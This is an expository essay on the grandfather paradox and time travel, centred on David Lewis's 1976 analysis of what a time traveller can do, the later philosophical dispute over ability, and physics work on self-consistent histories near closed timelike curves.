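# The grandfather paradox and David Lewis's analysis of what a time traveller can do

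## The paradox and Lewis's account of time travel, 1949–1976

The grandfather paradox is an argument against the possibility of travel into the past. Suppose that a man builds a time machine, goes back to a date before his father's conception and kills his grandfather. His father is then never born, and neither is he. But then nobody travels back to kill the grandfather, so if the killing happens, it also does not happen. Many people have taken this contradiction to show that nobody could ever visit the past. In the most influential reply, *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the American philosopher David Lewis argued that such journeys are possible and that the paradoxes show only how strange a world with time travellers would be.

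The subject came into academic philosophy through physics. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel published a solution to the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, that describes a rotating universe with closed timelike curves. These are paths through spacetime that a material object could follow and that return to the place and moment where they began. The shape of spacetime brings the traveller back without any jump or reversal in time, much as a long enough voyage west brings a sailor home from the east. These paths are everywhere in Gödel's universe. *Time and Causation in Gödel's Universe* explains that, for any two events in a body's history, some possible route leads from the later one to the earlier.

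Gödel used the model to argue that time does not objectively pass. He made the argument in a companion essay, which Passon, Benzmüller and Falkenburg (2023) reprint in *On Gödel and the Nonexistence of Time*. In relativity, observers in different states of motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous, so there is no single series of "nows" for reality to move through. The physicist James Jeans had thought that the average motion of matter defines a single world time, but Gödel's universe has no such time. Gödel then raised time travel as a difficulty for the model, imagining someone who flies a rocket round a wide curve into the recent past of a place where he once lived, finds his younger self, and does something to him that, by his own memory, never happened. Gödel replied that this counts against the model only if someone could really make the trip, and he thought the speeds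 and fuel required put it out of reach. That is a weak reply to a logical objection, because an impractical journey is still possible, and if it would make a contradiction true, something has gone wrong.

### Two arguments under one name

Smith (2026), in *On Lewis's Way Out*, points out that philosophers have used the name "grandfather paradox" for two different arguments. Gödel's passage is the earliest source he gives for the changing-the-past argument, which runs as follows:

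1. If anyone travelled into the past, a contradiction would be true, because the traveller would do something there that did not happen.
2. No contradiction can be true.
3. Therefore nobody can travel into the past.

Pinching the younger man's arm would raise the same paradox as killing him, provided that nobody in fact pinched him. The argument also doesn't depend on free will or on there being a traveller, as the philosopher of physics John Earman showed in 1972 with the example of an uncrewed rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket's program fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch goes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe coming back. If the rocket fires the probe, the probe arrives at an earlier time, the sensor detects it, the switch goes on, and the rocket does not fire. If the rocket does not fire, nothing arrives, the switch stays off,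 and the program fires the probe. So the rocket fires the probe if and only if it does not. In *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, Ismael (2003) prefers this case to that of the murderous grandson because it keeps out intuitions about freedom and agency.

The can-and-cannot argument is entirely about what an agent can do. Smith finds it in lectures that Lewis gave at Adelaide in 1971, which were unpublished until 2023. In the lectures, a time traveller named Oscar sits in an empty house with a loaded rifle while his grandfather, still a small boy, plays in a sandbox across the street.

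1. Oscar can kill his grandfather, since he has a good rifle, a clear view and a steady hand, and nobody is there to stop him.
2. Oscar cannot kill his grandfather, since without the grandfather there would be no father and no Oscar to do the shooting.
3. Nobody both can and cannot do the same thing.
4. Therefore there can be no such traveller as Oscar.

The changing-the-past argument does not apply to a traveller who goes home without firing a shot, because nothing he did conflicts with what happened. The can-and-cannot argument still applies, because its contradiction lies in what he is able to do once he has taken aim. Lewis answered that argument in 1976 by analysing the meaning of "can", using the story of a would-be assassin named Tim.

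The weak point of the changing-the-past argument is its first premise. Travel into the past does not by itself produce a contradiction, since the grandson could arrive, shoot and miss. The same objection applies to Earman's rocket, where a contradiction follows only if the sensor, the switch and the launcher all work exactly as designed. Smith maintains that Lewis was not discussing the changing-the-past argument in 1976, and that later readers found a reply to it in remarks he had made for a different purpose. Smith may be right about Lewis's intentions, but Lewis's account of time still gives a defender of time travel what they need, because it explains how someone could visit the past and act in it without changing it.

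### One timeline

A time traveller leaves, travels for an hour and arrives a century before he left. How can the same two events, departure and arrival, be separated by two unequal amounts of time? Lewis answers by distinguishing external time, which is time itself, from the traveller's personal time, which is roughly what his wristwatch measures. This is only a rough definition because a watch can run badly without making its owner a time traveller, so Lewis defines personal time more carefully by the role that time plays in an ordinary life. An ordinary person's stages, taken in order of date, show familiar regularities: memories accumulate, food digests, hair grows. These regularities break down when a time traveller's stages are taken in order of date, but exactly one way of numbering the stages, apart from the choice of where to put zero, restores them. That numbering is his personal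 time. We can therefore say "soon he will be in the past" without contradicting ourselves, since "soon" refers to his personal time and "past" to external time.

Lewis compares the traveller's life to a mountain railway. A place two miles due east may be nine miles down a line that starts out westward, but distance along the track is not an extra dimension of space. Where the line crosses over itself on a trestle, the same spot is both five and seven miles down the line. Similarly, one event can occupy two positions in a traveller's personal time. If he goes back and talks to his younger self, the conversation happens once in external time and twice in his life.

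The comparison also answers a cruder objection, that the description of time travel is inconsistent because it makes someone 51 years old only 21 years after her birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013) replies that if this were a contradiction, it would also rule out the travel into the future that special relativity predicts, in which a fast-moving traveller ages less than the people at home. In 1972, Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating reported measuring a very small version of this effect.

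Some writers had accounted for the two unequal durations by giving time a second dimension. An ordinary life would then run diagonally across a plane, advancing equally in both dimensions, and a time traveller's life would follow a bent path. Lewis sets this view aside because it does not give travellers what the stories describe, though he does not call it impossible. A traveller who goes back to the days of his childhood will not find his playmates, because they are still separated from him along the other dimension. Wasserman (2026), in an anniversary paper that takes over Lewis's title, *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, adds a reason he considers more important, which is that one dimension is enough once we distinguish personal time from external time.

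Lewis's view of change determines what a single timeline implies for the grandfather. On this view, people and things extend through time as they do through space, and are made up of temporal parts. A thing changes when its earlier parts differ from its later ones, as scenery changes from east to west. A momentary event has no earlier and later parts, so it cannot change. Lewis argues that the "original" 1921, in which the grandfather lived, and the "new" 1921, in which the grandson waits for him with a rifle, are the same year. That year sits at two places in the traveller's personal time, just as the trestle sits at two places on the railway line. So if nobody killed the grandfather in 1921, the grandson was there all along and failed to kill him.

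Lewis thinks nobody can change the past, the present or the future, if that means making an event happen first one way and then another. But people do make things different from how they would have been otherwise, and a time traveller can do this to the past simply by being there. So a traveller can affect the past without changing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller cannot even stir a speck of dust on a day when it lay still, but she may have helped make that day what it was.

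Lewis also considers a universe that branches when the grandson appears in 1920. In one branch nobody arrives from the future, the grandfather lives, and the grandson grows up and vanishes in his machine. In the other the grandson arrives and kills the grandfather, which prevents his own birth in that branch. This story is consistent, but it contains no change in the past. The year 1921 includes the events of both branches, and at every moment of the grandson's life, before and after the shot, it is true that the grandfather lives in one branch and dies in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Geoffrey Goddu and Peter van Inwagen have defended related models with a second time dimension, in which they argue that a traveller does change the past. Smith thinks that such a traveller only avoids the past, leaving it as it was and going to another version of it. They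 disagree about what counts as change, but both sides accept that the stories are coherent, and neither view requires a single past to be two ways at once.

Relativity poses a more awkward problem for Lewis's definition, which needs external time to be the same for everyone so that personal time has something to differ from. On the standard interpretation of relativity, there is no objective ordering of all events, and in Gödel's universe, where much of this discussion began, the idea of "time itself" does not apply at all. Wasserman suggests that Lewis could restrict his definition to possible worlds without relativity, or could say that our ordinary talk of time travel is too loose to settle the relativistic cases. The definition is therefore less general than it looks. The lesson about 1921 still holds, because it requires only that each event happen in one way. Garrett and Joaquin (2026),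 in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, observe that critics still ask whether time travel needs Lewis's picture of persons as extended in time, or his assumption that past, present and future are equally real.

### Causes that come after their effects

A time traveller who arrives in the past must be the same person who left. Lewis holds that what makes a series of stages one person is mostly mental continuity, and that this continuity must have the right causal basis, with each stage owing its character to the stages just before it in personal time. He illustrates this with a case of counterfeit time travel. A demon creates Fred out of thin air, choosing his characteristics at random. Much later another man, Sam, comes to resemble Fred as he was at his creation, and the demon destroys Sam at the moment the likeness is perfect. Sam's life followed by Fred's looks just like the life of someone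 who travelled into the past, but nobody has travelled, because Fred's character does not depend on Sam's. In a genuine case the arrival does depend on the departure, which comes later in external time. Travel into the past therefore needs backward causation, in which the effect comes earlier than its cause. For example, a punch thrown just before a traveller leaves may give him a black eye centuries earlier. Dowe (2021) notes in *Does Lewis' Theory of Causation Permit Time Travel?* that on a closed timelike curve no single step of the causal process runs backward; the reversal appears only over the journey as a whole.

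Philosophers had already argued that backward causation is impossible. The bilking argument tests the claim that one event, A, causes an earlier event, B. We wait to see whether B has occurred, then prevent A if it has and bring A about if it has not. If we succeed, one event occurs without the other, so A was not the cause. If we keep failing, the argument goes, then B must be causing A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that last step. Someone might find an old newspaper report of a friend's arrival from the future, rush to keep the friend away from the time machine, and slip on a banana peel. This would not show that the arrival caused the departure. The experiment also cannot begin if nobody can find out about B until A is over.

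Lewis also had a general theory of causation, and he said in 1976 that he had taken care not to rule out reversal. The theory, from 1973, rests on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. One event causes another if a chain of events connects them in which no member would have occurred without the one before. To decide what would have happened, we look at possible worlds, complete ways things might have gone. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Everything then depends on how we measure similarity, and in 1979 Lewis ranked the considerations in this order:

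1. Above all, avoid large and widespread violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Next, make the region of spacetime in which particular facts match ours perfectly as large as possible.
3. Next, avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to merely approximate resemblance.

Lewis's readers call the violations miracles, large or small. Suppose that a driver turns a car key and the engine starts. In the closest worlds where she doesn't turn it, everything matches our world until just before the turn, when a small miracle in her brain stops her, and the engine stays silent. For such a world to match ours perfectly again afterwards, every trace the turn left in sound, light and memory would have to appear without it, and so many scattered corrections would add up to a large miracle. None of the four rules mentions past or future. Causation usually runs forward because,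 in our world, events leave far more traces after them than before them. Lewis thought that causation might run backward wherever this pattern had a local exception.

Wasserman tests the ranking on two journeys, using characters from the film *Back to the Future*. Marty drives his time machine to 88 miles per hour in 1985 and appears in 1955. Wasserman considers what would have happened if Marty had decided not to. In one candidate world, a few extra neurons fire, he keeps his speed down, and nobody appears in 1955. In a rival world, the same neurons fire, but an exact duplicate of Marty appears from nowhere in 1955 at the right place and moment. The rival matches the actual world for thirty more years, which counts in its favour under the second rule. But it requires billions of atoms to assemble in an organised way without a cause, and that large miracle breaks the first rule. The closest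 world is therefore one in which nobody appears, so the arrival depends on the departure and, as Lewis wanted, Marty's driving causes his appearance thirty years earlier.

Now suppose Marty's friend Doc Brown uses a teleporter to send a single electron from 1985 to 1955. If he had left it switched off, either no electron would have appeared in 1955 or one would have appeared without a cause. An uncaused electron is a small miracle, which counts against a world under the third rule, but it preserves thirty more years of perfect match with the actual world, and the second rule outranks the third. The closest world is therefore one in which the electron appears anyway. Its appearance does not depend on the teleporter, so the teleporter did not cause it, and if time travel requires causation, the electron did not travel in time. Wasserman finds it implausible that a theory should make whether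 something counts as a time traveller depend on its size.

Dowe disagrees about what the electron shows, and his conclusion is worse for Lewis. He argues that a single particle leaves too few traces for the ranking to give causation a direction, so the theory struggles with lone particles in general. It would also fail for an electron that a button sends instantly to a distant place without sending it into the past. He then argues that the theory fails even for people. Suppose a traveller presses a button and arrives at an earlier date. In one world where he does not press it, nobody arrives. In another, he goes home, but a visitor from the future persuades him to come back and presses the button for him, so he arrives just as before. Both worlds match ours until the date of the arrival, and each contains one small miracle, so they are equally close to ours. Since the traveller arrives in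 one of them, Lewis's test implies that his pressing the button did not cause his arrival. Dowe allows an exception only where the past events that the button-press affects are kept apart from the events that led up to it, which is not the case in Tim's attempt on his grandfather.

If Dowe is right, Lewis's theory of causation rules out most of the time travel that Lewis set out to defend. This counts against the theory more than against the possibility of time travel. Someone who thinks Marty's driving obviously caused his arrival can take these cases as reasons to look for a better theory of causation, and the single consistent timeline does not depend on the 1979 ranking.

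### Causal loops

Backward causation allows causal loops, closed chains in which each event is among the causes of the next. Lewis was not sure whether backward causation always produces loops, and philosophers have since argued for both answers. In his example, a time traveller tells his younger self how to build a time machine. The younger man remembers the explanation, builds the machine years later, and goes back to give the same explanation. Neither could have learned the design any other way. The older man knows it because he remembers being told, and the younger because he has just heard it, which leaves the question of who worked it out.

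Wasserman thinks that asking where the information came from "in the first place" conflates two questions. In external time, the information first appears when the older man steps out of his machine. Along its own history, from speaker to listener to speaker again, it has no first moment, so there is no beginning to explain. Lewis grants that the loop as a whole may have no explanation, although every part has one. He finds this strange but not impossible, and compares it with things most people already accept as uncaused and inexplicable: God, the Big Bang, the entire infinite past of the universe, or the decay of a tritium atom.

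## Lewis's answer of 1976 and the dispute over ability

Someone could accept backward causation and causal loops and still think time travel is impossible because of what a traveller would be able to do once he arrived. Lewis answers this can-and-cannot argument with the story of Tim.

### Tim and Tom

Tim hates his grandfather, whose fortune from munitions later paid for Tim's time machine. Grandfather died in bed in 1957, when Tim, born in 1949, was a young boy. Tim travels to 1920, buys a first-rate rifle, practises for many hours, learns Grandfather's walking route to work and rents a room along it. On a winter day in 1921 he waits there as Grandfather approaches. Tim's father will not be conceived until 1922.

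By any usual test, Tim can kill Grandfather, who is twenty yards away. There is no wind, the door is locked, and Tim is a good shot at the peak of his training. Lewis adds a second sniper, Tom, who is waiting down the street for Grandfather's business partner. Tom has the same make of rifle as Tim and the same skill and intentions. He is not a time traveller, but someone has tricked him into believing he is one. The partner lived until 1934, so Tom fails. Nobody would conclude from this that Tom was unable to shoot the partner, and Tim has every advantage that Tom has.

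Yet it also seems that Tim cannot do it. Grandfather survived 1921, and there is only one 1921, so the story is consistent only if Tim fails. Lewis thinks Tim fails for some commonplace reason, such as a distracting noise, a missed shot or a loss of nerve, and that no special force needs to protect the past. Success takes luck as well as ability, and bad luck does not temporarily remove a person's ability. Later writers have disputed whether a failure that is certain in advance needs more explanation than this.

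### Ability as compossibility

Lewis holds that Tim can kill Grandfather and that Tim cannot, and that these claims are compatible because "can" shifts its meaning. To say that something can happen is to say that it is compossible, or jointly possible, with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are. Stated as a rule:

*Relative to a set of facts F, an agent can do A if and only if the agent's doing A is compossible with F.*

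An agent can do A relative to a set of facts F if and only if there is a possible world in which all the facts in F hold and the agent does A. Suppose a set G contains everything in F and more. Any world in which all of G holds is also one in which all of F holds, so whatever the agent can do relative to G, he can also do relative to F. Adding facts can therefore remove an ability but never create one. If F is empty, the agent can do anything that is possible at all, and if F includes every fact about what happens, he can do only what he actually does.

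Lewis's example is speaking Finnish. An ape cannot do it, because of facts about its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, relative to the corresponding facts about himself. But he never learnt the language, and relative to a larger set that includes this fact, he cannot speak it. Finnish lessons would give him the ability by making one of the facts in the larger set false, so they are no exception to the rule about adding facts.

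The two snipers' cases divide in the same way:

| | Facts we ordinarily count | Further facts in the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Tim | His rifle, skill and training, the clear line of fire, the locked door, the absence of any guardian | Nobody killed Grandfather in 1921; Grandfather begot Father in 1922; Father begot Tim in 1949 |
| Tom | The matching facts about his rifle, skill and position | The partner lived until 1934 |

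Each killing is compossible with the facts in the middle column, but not with the facts in both columns together. Lewis allows us to use either set of facts, as long as we use the same one throughout. The can-and-cannot argument uses the narrower set for "can" and the wider set for "cannot", so it does not show that Tim both can and cannot do something in the same sense.

### Why Tim puzzles us and Tom does not

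When we ask what someone can do, we usually leave out facts about the future and count some facts about the past. The partner's later life is plainly in the future when Tom takes aim, so we ignore it. Grandfather's later life is harder to place, because it lies in the external future of 1921 but comes before the ambush in Tim's personal time, if we extend that ordering to the events around him. Lewis admits that he told the story in the order of Tim's personal time to emphasize this second fact. His readers learn that Grandfather died in 1957 before they hear about the rifle, so they tend to treat his survival as settled. If Lewis had told it by date, the story would have begun with a stranger arriving in 1920.

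Lewis thinks a similar confusion underlies fatalism, the view that we can never do anything except what we actually do. He was not going to vote Republican in the autumn of 1976, and a fatalist could argue that this was already true in 1548 and that he therefore could not vote Republican. Lewis replies that the fact is about 1976 and is only described as if it were about 1548, and that it is irrelevant to what he can do. Time travel creates new ways to mistake a fact about the future for one about the past, because a fact about the external future can also belong to the traveller's own past.

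Tim remembers that Grandfather was alive during Tim's childhood, so as he waits with his rifle in 1921 he knows, or could work out, that he will fail. What someone knows cannot be false, so his success seems incompatible with a fact about that moment, and not just with facts about later years. Lewis separates Tim's belief that he will fail from the fact that the belief is correct, and that this is no accident. The belief is a fact about that moment, but it is compatible with his succeeding, since people often succeed when they expect to fail. Only the correctness of the belief rules out success, and that depends on what happens later.

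### If Tim had killed Grandfather

The two snipers still seem to differ. If Tom had killed the partner, the partner would have died thirteen years earlier than he did, and nothing paradoxical follows. But if Tim had killed Grandfather, Father and Tim would never have been born and there would have been no fortune to pay for the time machine. The killing would then not have happened, so it seems that contradictions would have been true.

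Lewis replies that we get this result only if we suppose that Tim succeeds and keep all the rest of his story. The same method produces a contradiction for Tom, because the rest of his story includes his failure. Lewis argues that we should instead change the rest of the story only as much as consistency requires. Tim might have been the grandson of a different man. Grandfather might have died in 1921 and miraculously come back to life. Or Tim might not have been a time traveller, but someone created out of nothing in 1920 with false memories. Lewis finds it hard to say which of these revisions is the smallest, but it is certainly smaller to revise the story in one of these ways than to have the killing both happen and not happen.

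### Is the act possible at all?

On the compossibility analysis, Tim can kill his grandfather only if there is at least one possible world in which he succeeds. An act that is impossible in itself is compossible with no facts, so he could not perform it relative to any set of facts. Vranas (2009), in *Can I Kill My Younger Self?*, argues that defenders of Lewis's solution have overlooked this. He imagines a traveller with a loaded gun standing over a sleeping boy who is an atom-for-atom duplicate of the traveller's younger self. The traveller can kill the duplicate. If the boy is instead the real younger self, the standard solution implies that the traveller can still kill him, relative to the facts about the gun and the sleeping boy. But this boy grows up to be the traveller, so if he were killed he would have to rise from the dead, which Vranas takes to be physically impossible. The solution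 therefore assumes that the killing is possible, which its defenders still need to show.

Vranas suggests a way to fill the gap. Just as a woman who died in 2010 could have died in 1990, a boy who in fact grew up to be the traveller could perhaps have failed to do so. In such a world, the traveller kills this boy and had a different childhood. But then, Vranas argues, the traveller can kill him in a straightforward sense, and we no longer need to say that "can" has shifted in meaning. He also grants that Lewis's own example may escape the criticism, since Father could have been born earlier, so killing Grandfather would not have prevented Father's birth. The objection is therefore more serious for stories about killing one's younger self than for Tim's.

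Loewenstein (2026), in *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic*, changes the example to block this response. Suppose Tim aims to undermine his own existence, by whatever means would do that in the world he is in. No possible world contains a success of this kind, so he cannot achieve it relative to any facts. In reply to similar arguments, Jenann Ismael had said that a phrase like "self-defeating" builds the failure into the description, much as "the times I didn't get through to my mother" picks out only unsuccessful phone calls. Loewenstein accepts that the description implies failure, but denies that this is the only reason failure is certain. Ismael's calls could have got through, but no attempt to undermine one's own existence could succeed.

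This is right about the act as Loewenstein describes it, but it may not refute Lewis, whose claim was about Tim's shooting a particular man. That man could have died in 1921, and if he had, shooting him would not have been self-undermining, because something else in Tim's history would have been different.

### "Won't" and "can't"

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, has the opposite worry, that compatibility with the facts is too easy a test. He assumes that by "compossible" Lewis meant logically compatible. But logic does not prevent an ape with an ordinary larynx from speaking Finnish, or a person from speaking a language he never learnt, so the analysis gives the wrong result in Lewis's own examples. Speaking Finnish is also logically compatible with Trump's being President, so the analysis implies that, relative to that fact, Garrett can speak Finnish,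 which he finds absurd.

A defender of Lewis can deal with the first two cases by requiring the act to be compossible with the facts and the laws of nature together, which is close to how Vranas understands the test. The Trump case shows that when F has nothing to do with the act, "can relative to F" means only that F does not rule the act out. What someone can do then depends almost entirely on the choice of facts, which Lewis leaves to context. In 2019 James Van Cleve objected that this leaves no answer to whether a man threatened by a crocodile can escape, all things considered. Garrett thinks Lewis would agree that there is no such absolute "can".

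Garrett's second objection concerns Lewis's reasons for saying that Tim cannot kill Grandfather. One is simply that nobody killed Grandfather in 1921. Let A be "Grandfather lived through 1921" and B be "Tim killed Grandfather in 1921". A is true, and A and B cannot both be true. It follows that B is false, but not that B is impossible. Alan Hájek suggested to Garrett that Lewis may have been reasoning that, since A is true, if B had been true, A and B would both have been true. This inference also fails. I lived through yesterday, but it does not follow that if someone had killed me yesterday, I would have both died and lived through the day.

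Garrett illustrates the point with a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921. Tim walks past it, and nothing stops him from closing it. He won't close it, because nobody did, but Garrett sees no sense in which he can't. Lewis could answer that he never called the killing impossible outright. His "cannot" was relative to the wider set of facts, and Tim cannot close the gate either, relative to the fact that it stayed open. This answer is consistent, but it makes the "cannot" very weak, since it applies to everyone who fails to do anything. Garrett had made a similar complaint in *Tim, Tom, Time and Fate* (2016). Lewis had called the wider way of speaking "semi-fatalist", and Garrett argued that if semi-fatalism is true of Tim, it is true of everyone, which he found troubling.

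Garrett appeals to what Tim's existence causally requires, rather than to the bare fact that Grandfather survived. Father and Tim would not have existed if Grandfather had not survived, so we should count this fact about the future when we ask what Tim can do in 1921. We should still leave out other facts about the future. If nobody shook Grandfather's hand in 1922, Tim can still shake it that year, though he won't. He can also kill the partner, because his own existence does not require the partner's survival. Tom has no such restriction, because his existence does not require anyone alive in 1921 to survive. Lewis's comparison of the two snipers therefore fails, and Tim is slightly less free than the people around him.

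This explains better than Lewis does why Tim's case seems special, and it keeps the rest of his solution, since Tim can still shoot in an ordinary sense. It is less clear how far the restriction extends. Garrett imagines that Tim's parents met only because of the Second World War, which would not have happened without Hitler, and asks whether there is then a sense in which Tim cannot go to Munich in 1921 and kill Hitler. He leaves the question open, but his principle seems to imply that there is.

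### Would he fail however he tried?

Vihvelin (1996), in *What time travelers cannot do*, denies that Tim is able, by ordinary standards, to kill Grandfather. She developed the argument further in 2020. When we say that someone is able to do something, we normally assume that she would succeed if she tried, or at least that she might. Vihvelin imagines Suzy, who goes back to kill the baby she once was and has failed five times. A sixth attempt would succeed only in worlds where the baby rises from the dead or a substitute takes her place and grows up to be the traveller. Vihvelin argues that such worlds are very unlike ours, and that by Lewis's own ranking of similarity, worlds in which Suzy slips or her gun jams are closer. She concludes that Suzy would have failed however often she tried.

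Vihvelin does not conclude that time travel is impossible or that Suzy's aim is faulty. An exact duplicate of Suzy standing in the same place could kill the baby. Vihvelin distinguishes narrow ability, which depends only on what a person is like in herself, from wide ability, which also depends on her circumstances. On her view, Tim has the narrow ability to kill Grandfather and lacks only the wide ability. But nobody, including Suzy, has even the narrow ability to kill her own younger self, because the laws of nature prevent someone killed as a baby from growing up.

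Richard Hanley defended Lewis in a 2021 paper, which *Introduction to Special Issue Time Travel* (2022) describes. He argues that Lewis's other views bring the successful worlds much closer. Lewis thought that a person survives if a machine records the complete state of her body, destroys it and builds a new one from the record. Suppose Suzy lives in a world with this technology and kills the baby shortly after a scan. On Lewis's view, a new baby made from the scan would be the same person, and she could grow up to be Suzy without violating the laws of nature. If nobody had scanned the baby, Suzy could use her time machine after the killing to go back and arrange it. Hanley thinks this story needs just one small miracle, while a world in which she fails needs two, one to make her attack the baby and another to supply the mishap.

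The defence will not persuade anyone who thinks that the rebuilt baby is merely a copy, because they will deny that Suzy has killed her younger self. It also requires a world where such scanners exist or could be built. Lewis gave Tim a time machine and a rifle, and if nothing in Tim's world could bring Grandfather back, Vihvelin's conclusion still holds for him.

Wasserman sides with Vihvelin. He agrees with Lewis that "can" depends on context, but he thinks we can state the paradox using only the sense that matters when people decide what to do. In that sense, walking across the room is an option for him, but walking across the ocean is not. We could blame him for breaking a promise to cross the room, but it would make no sense to blame him for breaking a promise to cross the ocean. Killing Grandfather is not an option for Tim in this sense, because Tim could not do anything unless Grandfather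 had survived.

But Wasserman still finds the comparison with Tom puzzling, because it is unclear what is holding Tim back. Tim is not in chains, nobody is threatening him, and being related to his target does not stop his finger from pulling the trigger. Wasserman suggests that not every limit on ability is a causal obstacle. For example, nobody can know something without believing it, because believing is part of knowing, even though no force prevents it. Perhaps, similarly, part of having an ability is that using it would be compatible with one's own causal history. On this view, Tim lacks the ability to kill Grandfather because his history includes Grandfather's survival.

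This condition is too strict. If nobody pinched Tim's cheek when he was a baby, that fact is part of his history too, yet it seems he could go back and pinch it. Andrew Law and Wasserman had earlier considered two narrower principles, which *Introduction to Special Issue Time Travel* also summarises. One holds fixed only the part of the past that causes the agent's behaviour. Under the other, no one can perform an act that would undermine itself. Under either principle, Tim could pinch the baby but could not kill Grandfather.

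Much of this disagreement is about which facts we ordinarily hold fixed when we say what someone can do. Lewis leaves out Grandfather's survival because it comes later than the shot in external time. Garrett and Wasserman include it because it is one of the causes of Tim's being there. In ordinary life the causes of an action always come before it, so we have never had to choose between time order and causation in deciding which facts to hold fixed.

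### Lewis's later account

Lewis returned to ability near the end of his life. According to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, in *Nihil Obstat*, an outline for a new paper was found among his papers after his death in 2001. *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”*, published as Lewis (2020), proposes that we are able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to our doing it. An obstacle is a robust preventer, meaning that it causes us not to do the thing and would still be there if circumstances were slightly different. Shackles, paralysis and phobias are obstacles, but bad luck is not, even when tiny details determine in advance that we will fail. A fact does not prevent an act merely by being incompatible with it, because then the fact that we won't do something would prevent us from doing it. Lewis agrees with Garrett that "won't" does not imply "can't".

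He also denies that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. A person with a stammer may be able to speak fluently as long as he does not try too hard. The example also counts against Vihvelin's weaker principle, that one is able to do something only if one might succeed if one tried. But it does not help Tim, because trying to shoot Grandfather does not take away any of Tim's skill.

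Lewis does not mention Tim in the outline, and it is not obvious what the new account implies about him. The test applies first to basic actions, such as moving a finger. We are able to do something more complicated if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that basic action. Nothing prevents Tim from pulling the trigger, so the question is whether pulling it would amount to killing Grandfather. Vihvelin says that it would not, since some mishap would always intervene, and Hanley tries to show in reply that it might. The new account therefore does not settle their dispute.

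Garrett thinks that Tim faces no obstacle, and objects that the account therefore provides no sense in which Tim can't kill Grandfather. He adds that it cannot explain why nobody can sit and stand at the same time, since nothing causes us to fail at that either. *Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, a blog post on the outline, suggests as a partial answer that Lewis was analysing only one sense of ability, the sense in which we can perform particular intentional actions that we do not perform, even if the laws of nature and the past determine everything we do. Lewis could still use his 1976 compossibility analysis for the other senses, including the one in which Tim cannot kill Grandfather.

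## Self-consistency in physics since the 1980s

Lewis needed only one consistent story about Tim, and a story in which he misses is enough. Physicists want to work out what follows from any given starting conditions, so they ask whether the laws of nature allow a consistent history for all of them. The coherence of Tim's story doesn't settle this, because somebody might still be able to set up a machine near a closed timelike curve in a way that leaves no consistent continuation under those laws.

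By the early 1980s the Russian physicist Igor Novikov had argued that events on a closed timelike curve act on one another around the whole loop, and so are already adjusted to each other. In 1990 he and six colleagues, including John Friedman and Kip Thorne, turned this idea into the self-consistency principle. They proposed that a solution to the equations of physics in a small region can occur in the real universe only if it extends to a solution for all of spacetime.

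The self-consistency principle combines a trivial claim, that history must be consistent, with one that could be false, that the laws of physics are the same near a time loop as elsewhere. If time loops brought new forces into play that jammed guns and deflected bullets, history would still be consistent, but the laws near a loop would be different. Novikov's group assumed there were no such forces and called their principle one of "no new physics". Lewis had made the same assumption when he had Tim fail for some commonplace reason.

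Novikov did not think the principle threatened free will in any new way, since gravity already stops us from flying, however much we want to. The comparison is not exact, because gravity restricts everyone alike, while the restriction on Tim depends on whose grandfather he is aiming at.

### Polchinski's billiard ball

Earman had used a rocket to keep free will out of the paradox, and the physicist Joseph Polchinski did the same with a billiard ball and a wormhole. A wormhole is a hypothetical tunnel through spacetime with a mouth at each end. If one mouth makes a fast round trip, less time passes for it than for the mouth that stayed put. An object can then enter the mouth that travelled and come out of the other at an earlier time. Polchinski imagined a ball that enters the wormhole, comes out before it went in, and hits its earlier self so hard that it never reaches the wormhole.

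Fernando Echeverria, Gunnar Klinkhammer and Thorne analysed this case in a 1991 paper, which is reprinted as a chapter of Klinkhammer's *Multiply Connected Spacetimes and Closed Timelike Curves in Semiclassical Gravity* (1992). They considered a slow, perfectly elastic ball with no internal parts, which starts in a region that no time loop passes through. They called its initial path "dangerous" if the ball would go through the wormhole and collide with itself, provided nothing hit it on the way in. For each path, they counted the histories that obey the laws of motion throughout. One might expect a dangerous path to have none.

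They found consistent histories in which the ball strikes its younger self a glancing blow. In one, the young ball gets a light tap on its left rear side on its way to the wormhole. The tap speeds it up a little and turns it slightly to the right, so it comes out of the wormhole on a slightly different line. On that line it almost passes behind its younger self but grazes it, which delivers the light tap. In a second solution, the tap lands on the front right side and slows the ball, which then almost gets past in front of its younger self.

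Both histories are small variations on the contradictory one. For a wide class of dangerous paths, Echeverria, Klinkhammer and Thorne found infinitely many more self-consistent histories, in which the collision happens farther from the wormhole and the ball goes through the wormhole several times before it meets itself again. They illustrate one with eight trips. Even a path that is not dangerous can have many continuations. A ball might fly straight past the wormhole, or an older version of itself might come out and knock it in. But a ball at rest far from the wormhole has only one possible future.

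Their main result covers paths that lie nearly in a plane with the line between the mouths, and balls much smaller than the mouths. They had no manageable way to treat paths that enter the wormhole farther from that plane, and in some extreme cases they relied on numerical spot checks, so they did not prove that every starting condition has a consistent history. They looked for a path with no solution but found none. *Billiard in the space with a time machine*, a later study of an elastic ball, concludes that all standard starting conditions, including the paradoxical ones, have a consistent continuation.

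More complicated objects are harder to analyse. In 1992 Novikov considered a bomb whose debris flies back through a wormhole and could set off the bomb before it explodes. He argued that such systems plausibly always have at least one consistent history, but Echeverria and his co-authors saw no hope of firm results for them. Waves that pass through one another without interacting are easier to analyse than balls. Friedman and Morris (1994), in *Existence and uniqueness theorems for massless fields on a class of spacetimes*, proved that consistent solutions exist around certain wormholes, but also found spacetimes with time loops in which a solution may not exist or may not be unique.

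The billiard ball thus had too many possible histories, whereas the fear had been that it would have too few. Someone who knew exactly how the ball started could not predict what it would do. Thorne and Klinkhammer hoped that quantum mechanics would give each possible outcome a definite probability. But Klinkhammer reports that in a rough calculation, the history in which the ball flies straight on already had a probability of 1, so adding the histories with collisions brought the total to more than 1. By 1992, other physicists had proposed fixing this by including histories with several self-collisions.

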